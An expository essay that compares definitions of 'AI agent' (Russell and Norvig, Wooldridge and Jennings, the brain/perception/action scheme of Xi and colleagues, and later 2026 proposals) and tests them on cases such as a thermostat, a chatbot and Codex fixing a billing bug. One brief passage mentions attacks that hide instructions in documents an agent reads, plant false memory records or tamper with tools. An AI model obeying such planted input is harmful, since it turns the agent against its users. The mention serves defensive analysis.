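# The brain, perception and action definition of AI agents, and what counts as an agent

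## What "agent" has meant in AI and in philosophy, and six cases to test a definition on

An AI agent is, roughly, a computer system that takes steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In the 2020s the term came to refer mostly to systems in which a language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the steps. Such a system might search the web, edit files or run programs, and its next step depends on the result of the last one. There is no agreed definition. A common one names three parts: a brain that reasons and plans, perception that takes in information, and action that affects the surroundings. Computer scientists were arguing over the word "agent" decades before language models could do any of this, and philosophers have debated what it is to act since Aristotle.

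Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the use of "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues, who described a unit of computation as an "active agent" that plays a role from a script. To show how the word is used now, she cites two papers from a single recent AI conference that both have "agent" in the title but whose methods have almost nothing in common. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other uses rewards to train programs to play hide and seek in an artificial environment.

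### From one call to an agent loop

A language model is a neural network that takes text, and often images or sound, and produces a continuation. In a single call, software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the end, and repeats this with the longer sequence until a special token marks the end of the answer. Engineers call this process inference. Translation, summarization and question answering all work this way, because each task becomes a text whose likely continuation is the answer.

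In the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write a call to the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. The call doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and the model retains nothing from the call. A second call can therefore take account of the first only if the new prompt includes the first exchange.

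The harness is the ordinary software around a model. It puts text into the model's prompt, executes tool calls and stores memory. A tool call is a request, such as for a search, a file edit or a command, that the model writes in an agreed format with the name of a tool and some arguments. The model can only produce this text, so the harness has to execute the call. In the agent loop, the harness calls the model, executes any tool call in the output, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until an output contains no tool call.

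Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes one such run in Codex CLI, a coding tool from OpenAI, where he is an engineer:

1. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex places this request after its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, and notes on file permissions and the current folder.
2. The first call to the model returns a tool call: run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.
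3. Codex runs the command on the user's machine and appends both the tool call and the printed file to the prompt.
4. Codex sends the longer prompt back to the model. The output may be another tool call, such as an edit to the file, and the cycle repeats. (Bolin's example skips the calls that write the diagram.)
5. The model returns an ordinary message reporting that the diagram is in place. With no tool call left to execute, Codex stops and waits for the user.

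The model's output, not Codex's code, determines the order of the steps, one call at a time. The memory of the run is mostly a growing text that the harness resends with each call, and each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next. When that text nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, called the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute.

The number of times an agent repeats the cycle depends on the task. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of rounds for agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The agents averaged 2.4 to 3.0 rounds on questions they could answer from a stored collection of Wikipedia passages, and 7 to 36.9 rounds on three sets of coding tasks.

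Even here, the meaning of "agent" varies. Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" interchangeably for the software that calls the model, while van Duijn and colleagues use "agent" for the model and the harness together.

### Sensors, actuators and the agent function

The definition that most students of AI learn is much older than these systems and comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators. The environment is whatever lies outside the system, supplies its inputs and can change in response to its outputs. A person has eyes as sensors and hands as actuators, while a robot has cameras and motors. Software receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets as sensory input, and acts by writing a file or just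 displaying something on a screen.

Russell and Norvig then make this precise. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and a percept sequence is the complete history of percepts so far. The agent function gives an action for every possible history. In the notation of the lecture slides for the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, it is

f : P* → A

where P* is the set of all finite percept sequences and A is the set of available actions.

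Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, so there are four possible percepts. It sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. A table of f has four rows for histories of one percept, 84 for histories of up to three, and about 1.4 million for histories of up to ten. A program of a few lines produces the same behaviour. Russell and Norvig's chapter therefore distinguishes the agent function, an abstract description of behaviour from the outside, from the agent program, the thing that runs. Two programs that work quite differently inside can have the same agent function, and both fit the definition equally well.

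The definition is also very easy to satisfy. A thermostat has a temperature sensor, a switch for the heating and a trivial agent function that depends only on the latest reading. The slides list thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig write that one could even treat a pocket calculator as an agent whose action on receiving "2 + 2 =" is to display "4", though doing so would teach us very little about calculators. They regard "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, "not an absolute characterization" that divides the world into agents and non-agents. That is a good defence of using the definition to organise a textbook, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a particular product is an agent, which is the question people now ask.

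The chapter does distinguish among agents by their rationality and autonomy. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected score on some performance measure, given its percepts so far and the knowledge its designer built in. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on that built-in knowledge instead of on what it has perceived. But these distinctions apply only among things that already count as agents, so a thermostat is still an agent even though it has little autonomy.

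### The weak notion and the stronger one

By the mid-1990s "agent" had become a fashionable word in software, and Hewitt had remarked at a workshop that the question "what is an agent?" was embarrassing for his field in the same way that "what is intelligence?" was for AI at large. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) quote him at the start of *Intelligent agents*, a survey that became a standard reference. They thought people could build useful things without agreeing on a definition, but feared that "agent" would become a "noise" word if nobody tried to define it.

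They found two usages. On the weak notion, which they considered fairly uncontroversial, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties. Autonomy means that it operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means that it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes. Pro-activeness means that it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal rather than only responding to events.

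"Autonomy" here differs from autonomy in Russell and Norvig. A thermostat is highly autonomous in the first sense because it runs for years without anyone touching it, but it has little autonomy in the second because it learns nothing in that time. Arguments about whether a system is "autonomous" often shift between the two senses.

The stronger notion adds that the designers build the system, or at least describe it, in terms that usually apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings illustrate the problem with this using an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is consistent with everything the switch does, but nobody needs it, because the mechanism is simple enough to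 understand directly. Computer science inherited from philosophy the dispute over whether talk of beliefs and desires identifies real agents or is only a convenient way of describing complicated things.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, the standard view in philosophy is that a being is an agent if and only if it can act intentionally, which philosophers usually tie to acting for a reason. In a very broad sense, anything that causes a change is also an agent, as in "chemical agent". Some philosophers defend a "minimal agency" for simple organisms that need not have beliefs. So when an engineer calls a program an agent, a philosopher will look for intentions, though the engineer may mean only that the program has inputs and outputs.

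### Six test cases

Definitions this far apart are hard to compare in the abstract. It helps to put the same few systems to each of them.

1. The thermostat hangs on a living-room wall, set to 20 °C. It turns the heating on when the air drops below 19 and off when it rises above 21.
2. The plain prompted model receives one prompt, say a German letter with a request for an English translation, and returns text. There are no tools and no second call.
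3. The chatbot with conversation history is the same model behind a chat window. Anthropic, for one, tells developers that its standard interface keeps nothing between requests by default, so the program behind the window has to send the full conversation again every time the user types something. Each new call still waits for the user.
4. The fixed workflow answers complaints for an online shop. A program calls the model once to sort each message by topic, a second time to draft a reply and a third time to check the draft against the refund rules, and then it sends the email. The designer wrote that order into the code, and the model has no say in it.
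5. The coding model in an agent loop is Codex at work on the README file. It has tools, and the model's output determines which one runs next and when the work is over.
6. The game-playing program is a chess engine that learned by reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens or weakens a system's outputs according to the reward that follows them. It played against itself and got a reward for winning. Its developers then froze its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into a move. It plays very well and will never learn anything more.

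Several of these cases differ from a similar case in one respect that a definition might depend on. The third differs from the second only in that its prompt includes earlier text. The fourth and fifth could use the same model and tools, but differ in what determines the order of steps. The thermostat and the chess engine both apply a fixed rule to their input, but an engineer chose the thermostat's rule, while the chess engine's came from training towards a goal.

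People who work on these systems disagree about which ones are agents. Bent quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who says that a model prompted once is clearly not an agent, that a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is, and that there is a grey zone in between. Van Duijn and colleagues, however, list a single plain query to a model as the first of their five "agent styles". This fits badly with their own statement that agents observe the effects of their actions and adapt to them. They also say that learning from experience is the most important mark of an agent. Taken strictly, this would exclude the frozen chess engine, and Codex too unless a growing prompt counts as learning.

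A good definition should separate the agents from the non-agents among the six cases, for a stated reason that relates to acting and that someone could check against the system. The textbook definition gives a reason, but it counts all six systems as agents because each takes something in and puts something out. Even the system that translates a letter qualifies, since Russell and Norvig count displaying text on a screen as an action.

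The weak notion of 1995 does better. The thermostat fails it because it never takes the initiative and communicates with nobody, and the plain prompted model fails because it does nothing until someone calls it. The chatbot has social ability but also waits for its user. The complaints workflow runs unattended, and whether it shows initiative depends on whether a plan its designer wrote counts as the program's own. Codex has the best claim to being an agent, at least between the user's request and the closing message. The chess engine responds to its opponent and plays to win, but fails because it lacks social ability. That condition made sense for Wooldridge and Jennings, whose survey opens with air-traffic control programs in neighbouring countries negotiating their way out of an emergency, but it seems irrelevant to whether a chess program acts.

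## The definition of an agent as brain, perception and action

Russell and Norvig's definition specifies an agent's sensors and actuators but leaves open what lies between them. In September 2023, Xi, Chen and colleagues, language researchers at Fudan University in China, proposed an answer for systems built on language models. In *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, they divide such a system into a brain, perception and action. They openly adopt the textbook idea, treating AI agents as artificial entities that sense, decide and act. They distinguish this from the philosophical sense of "agent" and leave aside whether a machine really has desires or a mind.

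### What each part contains

The brain is mostly a language model, and Xi and colleagues assign it far more functions than perception or action: conversation, knowledge, memory, reasoning, planning and coping with unfamiliar tasks. Its knowledge comes from training and includes grammar, professional subjects such as medicine, and common sense, for example that umbrellas protect against rain. Its memory is a record of past observations, thoughts and actions. When this record outgrows the context window, designers cut parts of it, summarise it, or store it elsewhere and retrieve the entries that score highest for recency, relevance and importance. Planning means breaking a task into smaller ones and revising the plan after feedback from people, the environment or another model.

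Perception converts information from outside into a form that the model can process. Text needs little conversion. For images, the simplest method in 2023 was to have a separate program write a caption, which loses much of what is in the picture. The alternative was to connect an image-processing network to the language model through a small trained layer. Xi and colleagues describe similar methods for sound, and they expect agents to gain touch, smell and GPS inputs later.

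Action covers text output, tool use, and embodied action, in which the model directs a robot or a character in a simulated world.

The three parts operate in a fixed order. Xi and colleagues give the example of a person asking whether it will rain. The perception module converts the question into something the model can use. The brain reasons from the current weather and weather reports on the internet. The action module replies and hands the person an umbrella. The cycle then repeats with whatever happens next.

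Handing over the umbrella takes at least two turns of the cycle, though the example presents it as one. The weather reports are on the internet, so the agent has to fetch them before its brain can reason from them. Fetching is tool use, which belongs to action, and the reports then have to come in through perception.

Xi and colleagues call brain, perception and action a conceptual framework, and they allow that a particular system may lack some of the components. Other researchers have since used the framework to describe what an agent is. In *Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey of systems in which several agents communicate, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write that an agent built on a language model "typically consists of" these three components. Text input and text output already count as perception and action, so the list does not by itself exclude a plain prompted model.

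### Why a language model should be the brain

Xi and colleagues argue for building agents on language models partly by comparing them with older technology. Early agents reasoned with hand-written logical rules and coped badly with uncertainty. Purely reactive agents responded fast but could hardly plan. Agents trained by reinforcement learning could master Go, but they needed enormous numbers of trials and their skill transferred poorly to other tasks. A language model can plan, respond to feedback, and attempt a new task without new training. That seems a sound reason to try language models in this role, and the results since 2023 support it.

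They also argue from the four properties in the 1995 weak notion of agency. On autonomy, they point out that a model can carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions and can produce ideas that nobody programmed into it. Their main example is Auto-GPT, an early agent program that receives a task and tools, then makes and executes a plan. But Auto-GPT is a model with a harness, and the model alone would return one answer and stop.

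Reactivity is a weak point, which they partly concede. A language model traditionally handles only text, so they point to what designers can add, such as image input, tools and robot bodies. They also admit that the model is slow to act in the world because it must first write out a thought or a tool call, which they compare to a person thinking before acting.

Pro-activeness is the hardest property for the paper to establish. The paper acknowledges that predicting the next token does not look like wanting anything, but replies that, according to some experiments, models form partial representations of the beliefs and intentions of whoever wrote the text they are continuing. It adds that models can break a goal into steps and change a plan when circumstances change. Neither point quite establishes initiative, because a novelist can represent a murderer's intentions without having them, and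 a system can be very good at planning while never starting anything until someone prompts it.

Social ability is the easiest of the four properties to attribute to a language model. Wooldridge and Jennings had in mind special languages for programs to communicate in, whereas a language model can use ordinary language with people and other models. The case for the other three depends largely on things outside the model. That isn't a serious problem for Xi and colleagues, because they propose the model as the main part of an agent's brain, not the whole agent.

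### A bug fix, event by event

The definition is easier to judge with a realistic task. Suppose a company rents out power tools, and a programmer tells Codex, the coding model in an agent loop, that invoices charge customers for one day too few. A run might go like this.

| Event | Label |
|---|---|
| The harness adds the programmer's report to the prompt | Perception |
| The model's output names the billing code as a likely place and requests a search for "invoice" | Brain |
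| The harness runs the search | Action |
| The harness adds the list of matching files to the prompt | Perception |
| At the model's request, the harness opens `billing.py` and adds its text to the prompt | Action, then perception |
| The model's output identifies the fault: the code subtracts the first date from the last, which drops a day | Brain |
| The model writes a correction and the harness changes the file | Brain, then action |
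| The harness runs the project's tests and adds the result, one failure, to the prompt | Action, then perception |
| The model's output traces the failure to a second function that already added a day, and requests its removal | Brain |
| The harness makes the change and runs the tests again, and they pass | Action, then perception |
| The model writes a closing message to the programmer | Action |

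Some of these labels come easily. Changing a file is an action by anyone's standard, and the programmer's report is plainly input.

Opening `billing.py` is harder to classify. It is a tool call, like the edit, so it belongs under action. But it changes nothing in the project, and its only purpose is to get information, which is the role of perception. Xi and colleagues run into the same difficulty in their survey. They list observation among the main embodied actions, next to moving objects and moving around, but under perception they describe agents that hear by calling speech-recognition tools. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) avoids the choice by discussing "Perception and Action" under one heading, with tools as the usual interface to the environment.

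There is a reasonable repair, which is to separate the request from the result. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, write the cycle as a series of functions. At step t,

x_t = enc(o_t)  
h_t = u(h_{t−1}, x_t)  
a_t = π(h_t, x_t)  
E_{t+1} = f_env(E_t, a_t)

Here o_t is the raw observation, and enc turns it into tokens, x_t. The function u updates the history h, which is the memory. The policy π produces an action a_t from the history and the new input. The action changes the environment from E_t to E_{t+1}, which yields the next observation. The request to open `billing.py` is a_t, and the text of the file is o_{t+1}. Similarly, the command to run the tests is an action, and the test output is the next observation.

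This works, but "perception" now means whatever comes in across a boundary, and "action" means whatever goes out. In Codex the same harness handles both, so there is no separate perception module.

Memory is awkward for another reason. The text of `billing.py` is perception when it first arrives. At the next call the harness sends the same text again, but now it is memory, which Xi and colleagues place in the brain. Part of the brain is therefore text that the harness keeps. The closing message raises the opposite problem. The model produces it token by token, just as it produced the diagnosis of the fault, but the message counts as action because it is a reply to the programmer.

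Technical change has also moved the boundary between perception and brain. The image-processing networks that Xi and colleagues describe were usually separate from the language model. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) reports that by 2024 developers had turned to models such as GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, which process text, images and sound within an increasingly unified network. If the programmer pastes a screenshot of a wrong invoice into such a model, the network that serves as the "brain" also does much of the "perception".

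### Other lists of parts

Several competing lists appeared at about the same time. One that circulated widely in 2023 also called the model the agent's brain, but listed planning, memory and tool use as separate components and had none for perception. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) divides an agent into four modules: profile, memory, planning and action. The profile describes the agent's role, usually in a few lines of the prompt such as "you are an outgoing person". Many of the systems reviewed simulate people, and the profile determines much of how those agents behave, which helps explain why it is listed alongside memory. The survey has no perception module either. It puts information from the environment under memory, and tools under action.

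*Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a 48-author book that models agents on the human brain, has the most elaborate scheme. It divides the agent into perception, cognition and action (reprinted in instalments in RealKM's *Advances & challenges in foundation agents*, 2025). Cognition contains memory, a model of the world, emotional state, goals, reward, learning and reasoning. Planning and decision-making are "mental actions", which either refine the agent's internal representations or select an external action. Liu and colleagues include so much because, in their view, designers had been attaching modules to language models piecemeal. They use the brain as an inspiration and do not propose to copy it.

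Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Agents in Software Engineering*, reviewed 115 papers on programming and settled on perception, memory and action. They class reasoning as an "internal action" and the knowledge in the model's parameters as a kind of memory, so their scheme has no brain. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*, describe both main 2023 lists and then also adopt perception, memory and action.

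| Scheme | Main parts | Memory | Planning or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Brain, perception, action | Inside the brain | Inside the brain |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | Profile, memory, planning, action | A separate part | A separate part |
| Liu and colleagues | Perception, cognition, action | Inside cognition | Mental actions within cognition |
| Wang, Zhong and colleagues | Perception, memory, action | A separate part | A kind of action |
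| Zheng and colleagues | Perception, memory, action | A separate part | A kind of action |

Some of this disagreement reflects when people were writing. In 2023, planning often involved extra software. In Tree of Thoughts, which Wang, Ma and colleagues describe, a program calls the model for each step of reasoning, arranges the steps as branches of a tree and searches it for the best plan. In other methods, the model translates the problem into a formal language and a conventional planning program solves it. It was therefore natural to draw planning as its own box. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models that try alternatives and correct themselves within a single output, as *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* explains, and for those models planning is now mostly part of the brain.

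The rest looks like a matter of classification. Two people could watch Codex fix the invoices, agree about every event in the run, and still disagree on whether its memory is a separate part. The choice matters only when someone uses a list of parts to decide what counts as an agent. If memory is a separate part that every agent must have, a system can fail to qualify because it lacks memory. If planning is a kind of action, a model that reasons before answering has already acted, even if it never affects anything outside itself.

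### The case for the definition

People who use the component definition could accept most of this. They use the parts to organise a large and disorderly subject, which doesn't require clear boundaries between them. Wang, Ma and colleagues observe that before the surveys of 2023, researchers had proposed agent designs independently and made little effort to compare them.

The definition also connects new systems to older theory. *1.3 Agents Situated in Environments*, from artint.info's online AI textbook, describes an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, which applies to robots as well as programs. The definition also corresponds fairly exactly to Russell and Norvig's. Perception supplies the percepts, the brain takes the place of the agent program, and action carries out the output. This correspondence helps explain why the lists put memory in different places. The agent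 function depends on the whole percept sequence, but its mathematical definition doesn't need to specify where that history is kept. An engineer has to store it somewhere, and can reasonably count the store as part of the brain or as something the brain consults.

The definition has lasted well as a shared vocabulary. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) cites Xi and colleagues, among others, for the idea that agents perceive environments, reason through objectives and execute actions. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes a model as the "cognitive core" of a loop that perceives, reasons, acts and revises its behaviour. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, teaches developers a similar cycle in its *core modules*, starting with a perception module. There is less agreement on the exact three parts than on the general idea. *From Language to Action* (2025) gives profile,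 memory, planning and action as a "widely adopted architecture", and even Yan and colleagues, who state the three-part version plainly, use the four-part one in their introduction.

At least one team has used the scheme to design a working system. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) describes an agent that manages a building's energy use. The agent has three modules, and the central one is a "brain" that holds the language model, its standing instructions and its memory.

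The parts are useful for comparing designs because a researcher can vary one and hold the others fixed. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) is about language models that operate smartphones. It compares agents that receive the text on the screen with agents that receive a screenshot. That is a question about perception, and anyone who knows the vocabulary can see at once what the comparison is meant to isolate. (In this study "brain" refers to the planning module, and memory is separate.)

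The same division helps people decide where to look when something goes wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how users respond to agents that an attacker has compromised, sorts attacks by component, which is practical because each category suggests a different thing to protect. An attacker can corrupt perception by hiding instructions in a document the agent will read, memory by planting false records, and action by tampering with a tool.

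Ordinary mistakes are harder to attribute to the brain, perception or action. Aghzal and colleagues studied a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it navigated live websites. At each step the prompt listed the actions available on the page, and the model was supposed to pick one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list.

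This looks like an action error, since the command was invalid. But a simple classifier that read the network's internal state could predict such errors before the model produced the first token of its answer. It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also scrambled the list of actions in cases where the model had chosen correctly. In half of those cases, the model had already used the same value at an earlier step and could recover it from the record of its past actions. Scrambling the list changed the model's choice only when the list was the sole source for it. The errors therefore involved the model's input, memory and strategy, and Aghzal and colleagues conclude that agent failures develop across several components and many steps. An engineer who classed the CarMax mistake as an action error and repaired the typing tool would not fix it. The division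 into parts was still useful in the experiment, because the researchers could learn this only by disturbing the list while leaving the history unchanged.

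## How well the definition separates agents from plain prompted models

Text counts as both perception and action for Xi and colleagues, so the model that translates a German letter meets their definition in three steps:

1. The letter reaches the model as text, and textual input is perception.
2. The model's knowledge of German and English produces the translation. Xi and colleagues place knowledge of languages in the brain, and mention that an agent with enough of it needs no separate translation model.
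3. The model returns English text, and textual output is action.

The definition's three parts don't exclude the model, even though it keeps no record of earlier letters and can't search the web. Xi and colleagues write that "not every specific component will be used in all studies".

Some engineers accept plain prompted models as agents. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, defines an AI agent as "a prompt-and-response system component, with or without access to tools". She wanted one vocabulary for the building blocks of 22 systems, from office assistants to coding tools. In her usage, the prompt is the main thing that defines an agent, and a developer can in principle swap the model behind it. The complaints workflow therefore contains three agents, one that sorts, one that drafts and one that checks, even if all three prompts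 go to the same model.

Weber can use such a loose definition because she describes the interesting differences separately, such as how many model calls a task takes and when the user can intervene. She also notes that other writers reserve "agent" for systems that use tools, can plan, or have some control over their own sequence of steps. A buyer who asks whether a product is an agent learns from her definition only that the product calls a model.

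### Three readings and two hard cases

Under a literal reading of the component definition, any input is perception and any output is action. The definition excludes the translator only if we read stricter requirements into the three parts.

The channel reading, which requires tools or some input or output other than text, has some support in the survey. Xi and colleagues write that the core purpose of perception is to extend an agent beyond text, and they describe elevating language models "to the status of agents" while equipping them with wider perception and action. That wording suggests a text-only model without tools is not yet an agent.

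The feedback reading requires the cycle to repeat, with the result of one action forming part of the next input. This reading also has some support in the text, as Xi and colleagues write that by repeating the process an agent "can continuously get feedback and interact with the environment", though "can" describes an ability rather than a requirement. In the notation used earlier for the agent cycle, the feedback reading requires a further action a_{t+1} that depends on o_{t+1}, the observation that follows a_t. The translator doesn't meet this requirement because it stops after a_1.

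Two more systems help distinguish these readings. An image captioner passes each picture in a photo archive through an image-processing network and a language model, and returns a sentence such as "two children on a beach". The captioner has all three parts but is hardly an agent. A text-only negotiator haggles by message over the price of a used van. Its standing instructions state the most the buyer will pay, and whenever the seller replies, the harness adds the reply to the conversation and calls the model again. The negotiator has no tools, but it is quite natural to call it the buyer's agent, and its messages may lead to a sale.

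| System | Permissive reading | Channel reading | Feedback reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only if a fixed rule is a brain | Only if a fixed rule is a brain | Only if a fixed rule is a brain |
| Plain prompted model | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Chatbot with history | Agent | Not an agent | Agent, through the user's replies |
| Fixed workflow | Agent | Agent, because it sends email | Not an agent |
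| Codex in an agent loop | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Chess engine | Agent | Agent | Agent, through the opponent's replies |
| Image captioner | Agent | Agent | Not an agent |
| Text-only negotiator | Agent | Not an agent | Agent |

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what "brain" means, not on which reading of the definition we use. The heating it turns on changes the temperature it measures next, but comparing two temperatures is hardly reasoning or planning. If "brain" strictly means a language model, neither the thermostat nor the chess engine is an agent, though the reason has little to do with acting.

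The permissive reading includes Codex and the negotiator, but only because it includes everything. Its plain errors are the translator and the captioner.

The channel reading excludes the translator but gets both hard cases wrong. Counting the captioner as an agent is especially awkward because Xi and colleagues list captioning as one method an agent's perception module can use, so part of one agent's perception would be a complete agent by itself. The reading also depends too much on the format of the input. If the user sends the translator a photograph of the German letter instead of the typed text, the translator becomes an agent because it now has a non-text channel, although it does the same job and stops at the same point. The chess engine's classification has a similar problem, since a position and a move can be written as a few characters of text.

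The feedback reading classifies the translator, the captioner and the negotiator correctly, but it needs more careful wording. Even within a single call, output affects later input, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. The complaints workflow also feeds the result of one call into the next. To exclude these cases, the feedback has to come from the environment, meaning something outside the system that responds to what the system did. Examples are tests that pass or fail after Codex edits a file, and a seller who rejects an offer.

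With that wording, the chatbot still counts as an agent, because the user's next message usually responds to the last answer. Requiring the cycle to run without a person supplying each turn would exclude the chatbot, but it would also exclude the negotiator and a chess engine playing against a human, since both wait for the other side's move. The negotiator works the same way as the chatbot, with different standing instructions. People care about the difference between them because the negotiator has a goal that the other party may resist, but none of the definition's three parts includes a goal.

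### The payroll program

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared about ten definitions then in use, including Russell and Norvig's, and found the same difficulty with ordinary software. They pointed out that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and input counts as sensing and output as acting, then "every program is an agent". Read permissively, the component definition inherits this problem from Russell and Norvig's textbook.

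Their own definition has more conditions. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. A designer can build in the agenda, so the system doesn't have to invent its own goals.

Franklin and Graesser test this on a payroll program. One could say that the program senses through its input and acts through its output, but it fails the test because its output would not normally affect what it senses later. It also lacks continuity over time, because it runs once and then waits until someone calls it again. Likewise, they say that a spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, while one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might well be.

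This is clearly the feedback reading, and it puts the translator, the captioner and the complaints workflow in the same class as the payroll program. The complaints workflow belongs there because it handles each message from start to finish and then waits for an unrelated one. Codex fits the definition well. Franklin and Graesser remark that a software agent, once started, typically runs until it decides to stop, which describes Codex up to its closing message.

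Franklin and Graesser also accept that a thermostat and a bacterium satisfy every condition, which many readers will dislike, and they admit that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful without further subdivision. Their payroll example is less clear-cut than it looks. Many payroll programs add each month's pay to a running total for the year and read that total the following month, so their output does affect their later input. The word "normally" in Franklin and Graesser's account obscures this. The agenda condition won't exclude such a program either, if a designer's purpose is enough to give a thermostat an agenda. Requiring a response from outside the system also helps here, because a stored total comes back exactly as the program left it.

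Their discussion requires that an agent not need anyone else to supply its input or to interpret and use its output, but their final definition omits this condition. The condition would exclude the chatbot, which depends on a user for both. Whether it excludes the chess engine depends on whether the opponent counts as supplying the engine's input or as part of its environment.

Franklin and Graesser also hold that a system is an agent only relative to an environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room. Likewise, the chess engine gets feedback over a full game but none when someone asks it for the best move in a single puzzle.

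### Clauses that writers added in 2026

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) compares working agents with language models that are asked, as a safety test, what they would do in some situation. It covers four points: inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. Perception, action and the brain account for all of these except interactions, which suggests that the definition's list of parts is missing interaction. A model answering a questionnaire gives a single response, and nothing it writes changes the situation it faces next.

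Other work from 2026 keeps something like the three parts and adds a condition. The simplest such condition names what to exclude. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), which advises small and medium-sized companies on automation, defines agentic AI as a system that can interpret a goal, break it into steps, find relevant knowledge, call tools, monitor intermediate results, and return or execute a result within set limits. It adds that this excludes "simple chat interfaces that only answer questions".

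Among the test cases, the definition excludes the translator, the captioner and the chatbot, and it includes Codex. If it requires the system to break down the goal itself, it also excludes the complaints workflow, whose designer did that in advance. But it excludes the text-only negotiator too, because the negotiator has no tools. The definition's exclusion also refers to an interface, which is what the user sees, while the rest of the definition is about what happens behind it. If a question typed into a chat window takes several searches to answer, the system breaks down a goal and calls tools even though it "only" answers a question.

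A stronger condition is that the system must change other systems. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, report how a global bank compared ten agent platforms. The bank defines agentic AI as systems that achieve goals for a user or another system by autonomously forming and executing a sequence of actions that "invoke other systems and change their state". Ali and colleagues write that the requirement to change state separates agentic AI from conversational assistants.

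The condition excludes the translator and a chatbot that only talks, but it also excludes agents that only look things up. Koch and Wellbrock recommend that companies begin with a "read-first" agent, which can search, compare and draft but can't write anything back to the company's systems. Such an agent may run many searches, choosing each one based on the results of the last, and it would still fail the condition. Codex would pass or fail depending on its permissions. If a programmer asks it why invoices are a day short, and lets it read the billing code but not edit it, it fails, although it goes through nearly the same loop as it would if it could edit the code.

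The bank's comparison itself included retrieval tasks, in which a system finds passages in documents and answers from them, and those needn't change any records. The formal model in the same paper is also wider than the bank's definition. It gives the set of possible actions as

A = A_tool ∪ A_msg ∪ A_text

that is, tool calls, messages to people or other agents, and text output. The model uses tool calls to represent changes of state. The van negotiator acts only by message, so it counts as acting in the formal model but probably not as agentic under the bank's definition, even if the seller ends up parting with a van.

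Ali and colleagues give a good reason for the condition, since mistakes by state-changing systems spread into records and later decisions. A bank deciding which systems need extra controls should care a great deal about that. But this is a reason to treat those systems as riskier, and a system can be an agent without being very risky.

The other additions concern the loop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by five operations organised around a task: perception, maintaining state, reasoning and decision-making, action, and "feedback adaptation". According to the paper, this closed loop separates agents from single model calls, static retrieval systems, and fixed scripts that do not revise their behaviour as observations change.

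This agrees with the feedback reading on the translator, the captioner, the negotiator and Codex. The thermostat is harder to classify because its output changes with the temperature while its rule stays the same, and either could be called its "behaviour". In their account of how agent engineering developed, Guo and colleagues also write that a single prompt wrapped around one model can still work as a "lightweight agent". That is hard to reconcile with a definition meant to exclude single-shot calls, unless the prompt runs inside a loop.

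The fifth operation, feedback adaptation, also differs in kind from the first four. An engineer can usually identify the code that brings in an observation or carries out an action, whereas feedback adaptation is a relation between the operations, in which later actions depend on the results of earlier ones. Including it means the definition covers how the parts must be connected as well as what they are.

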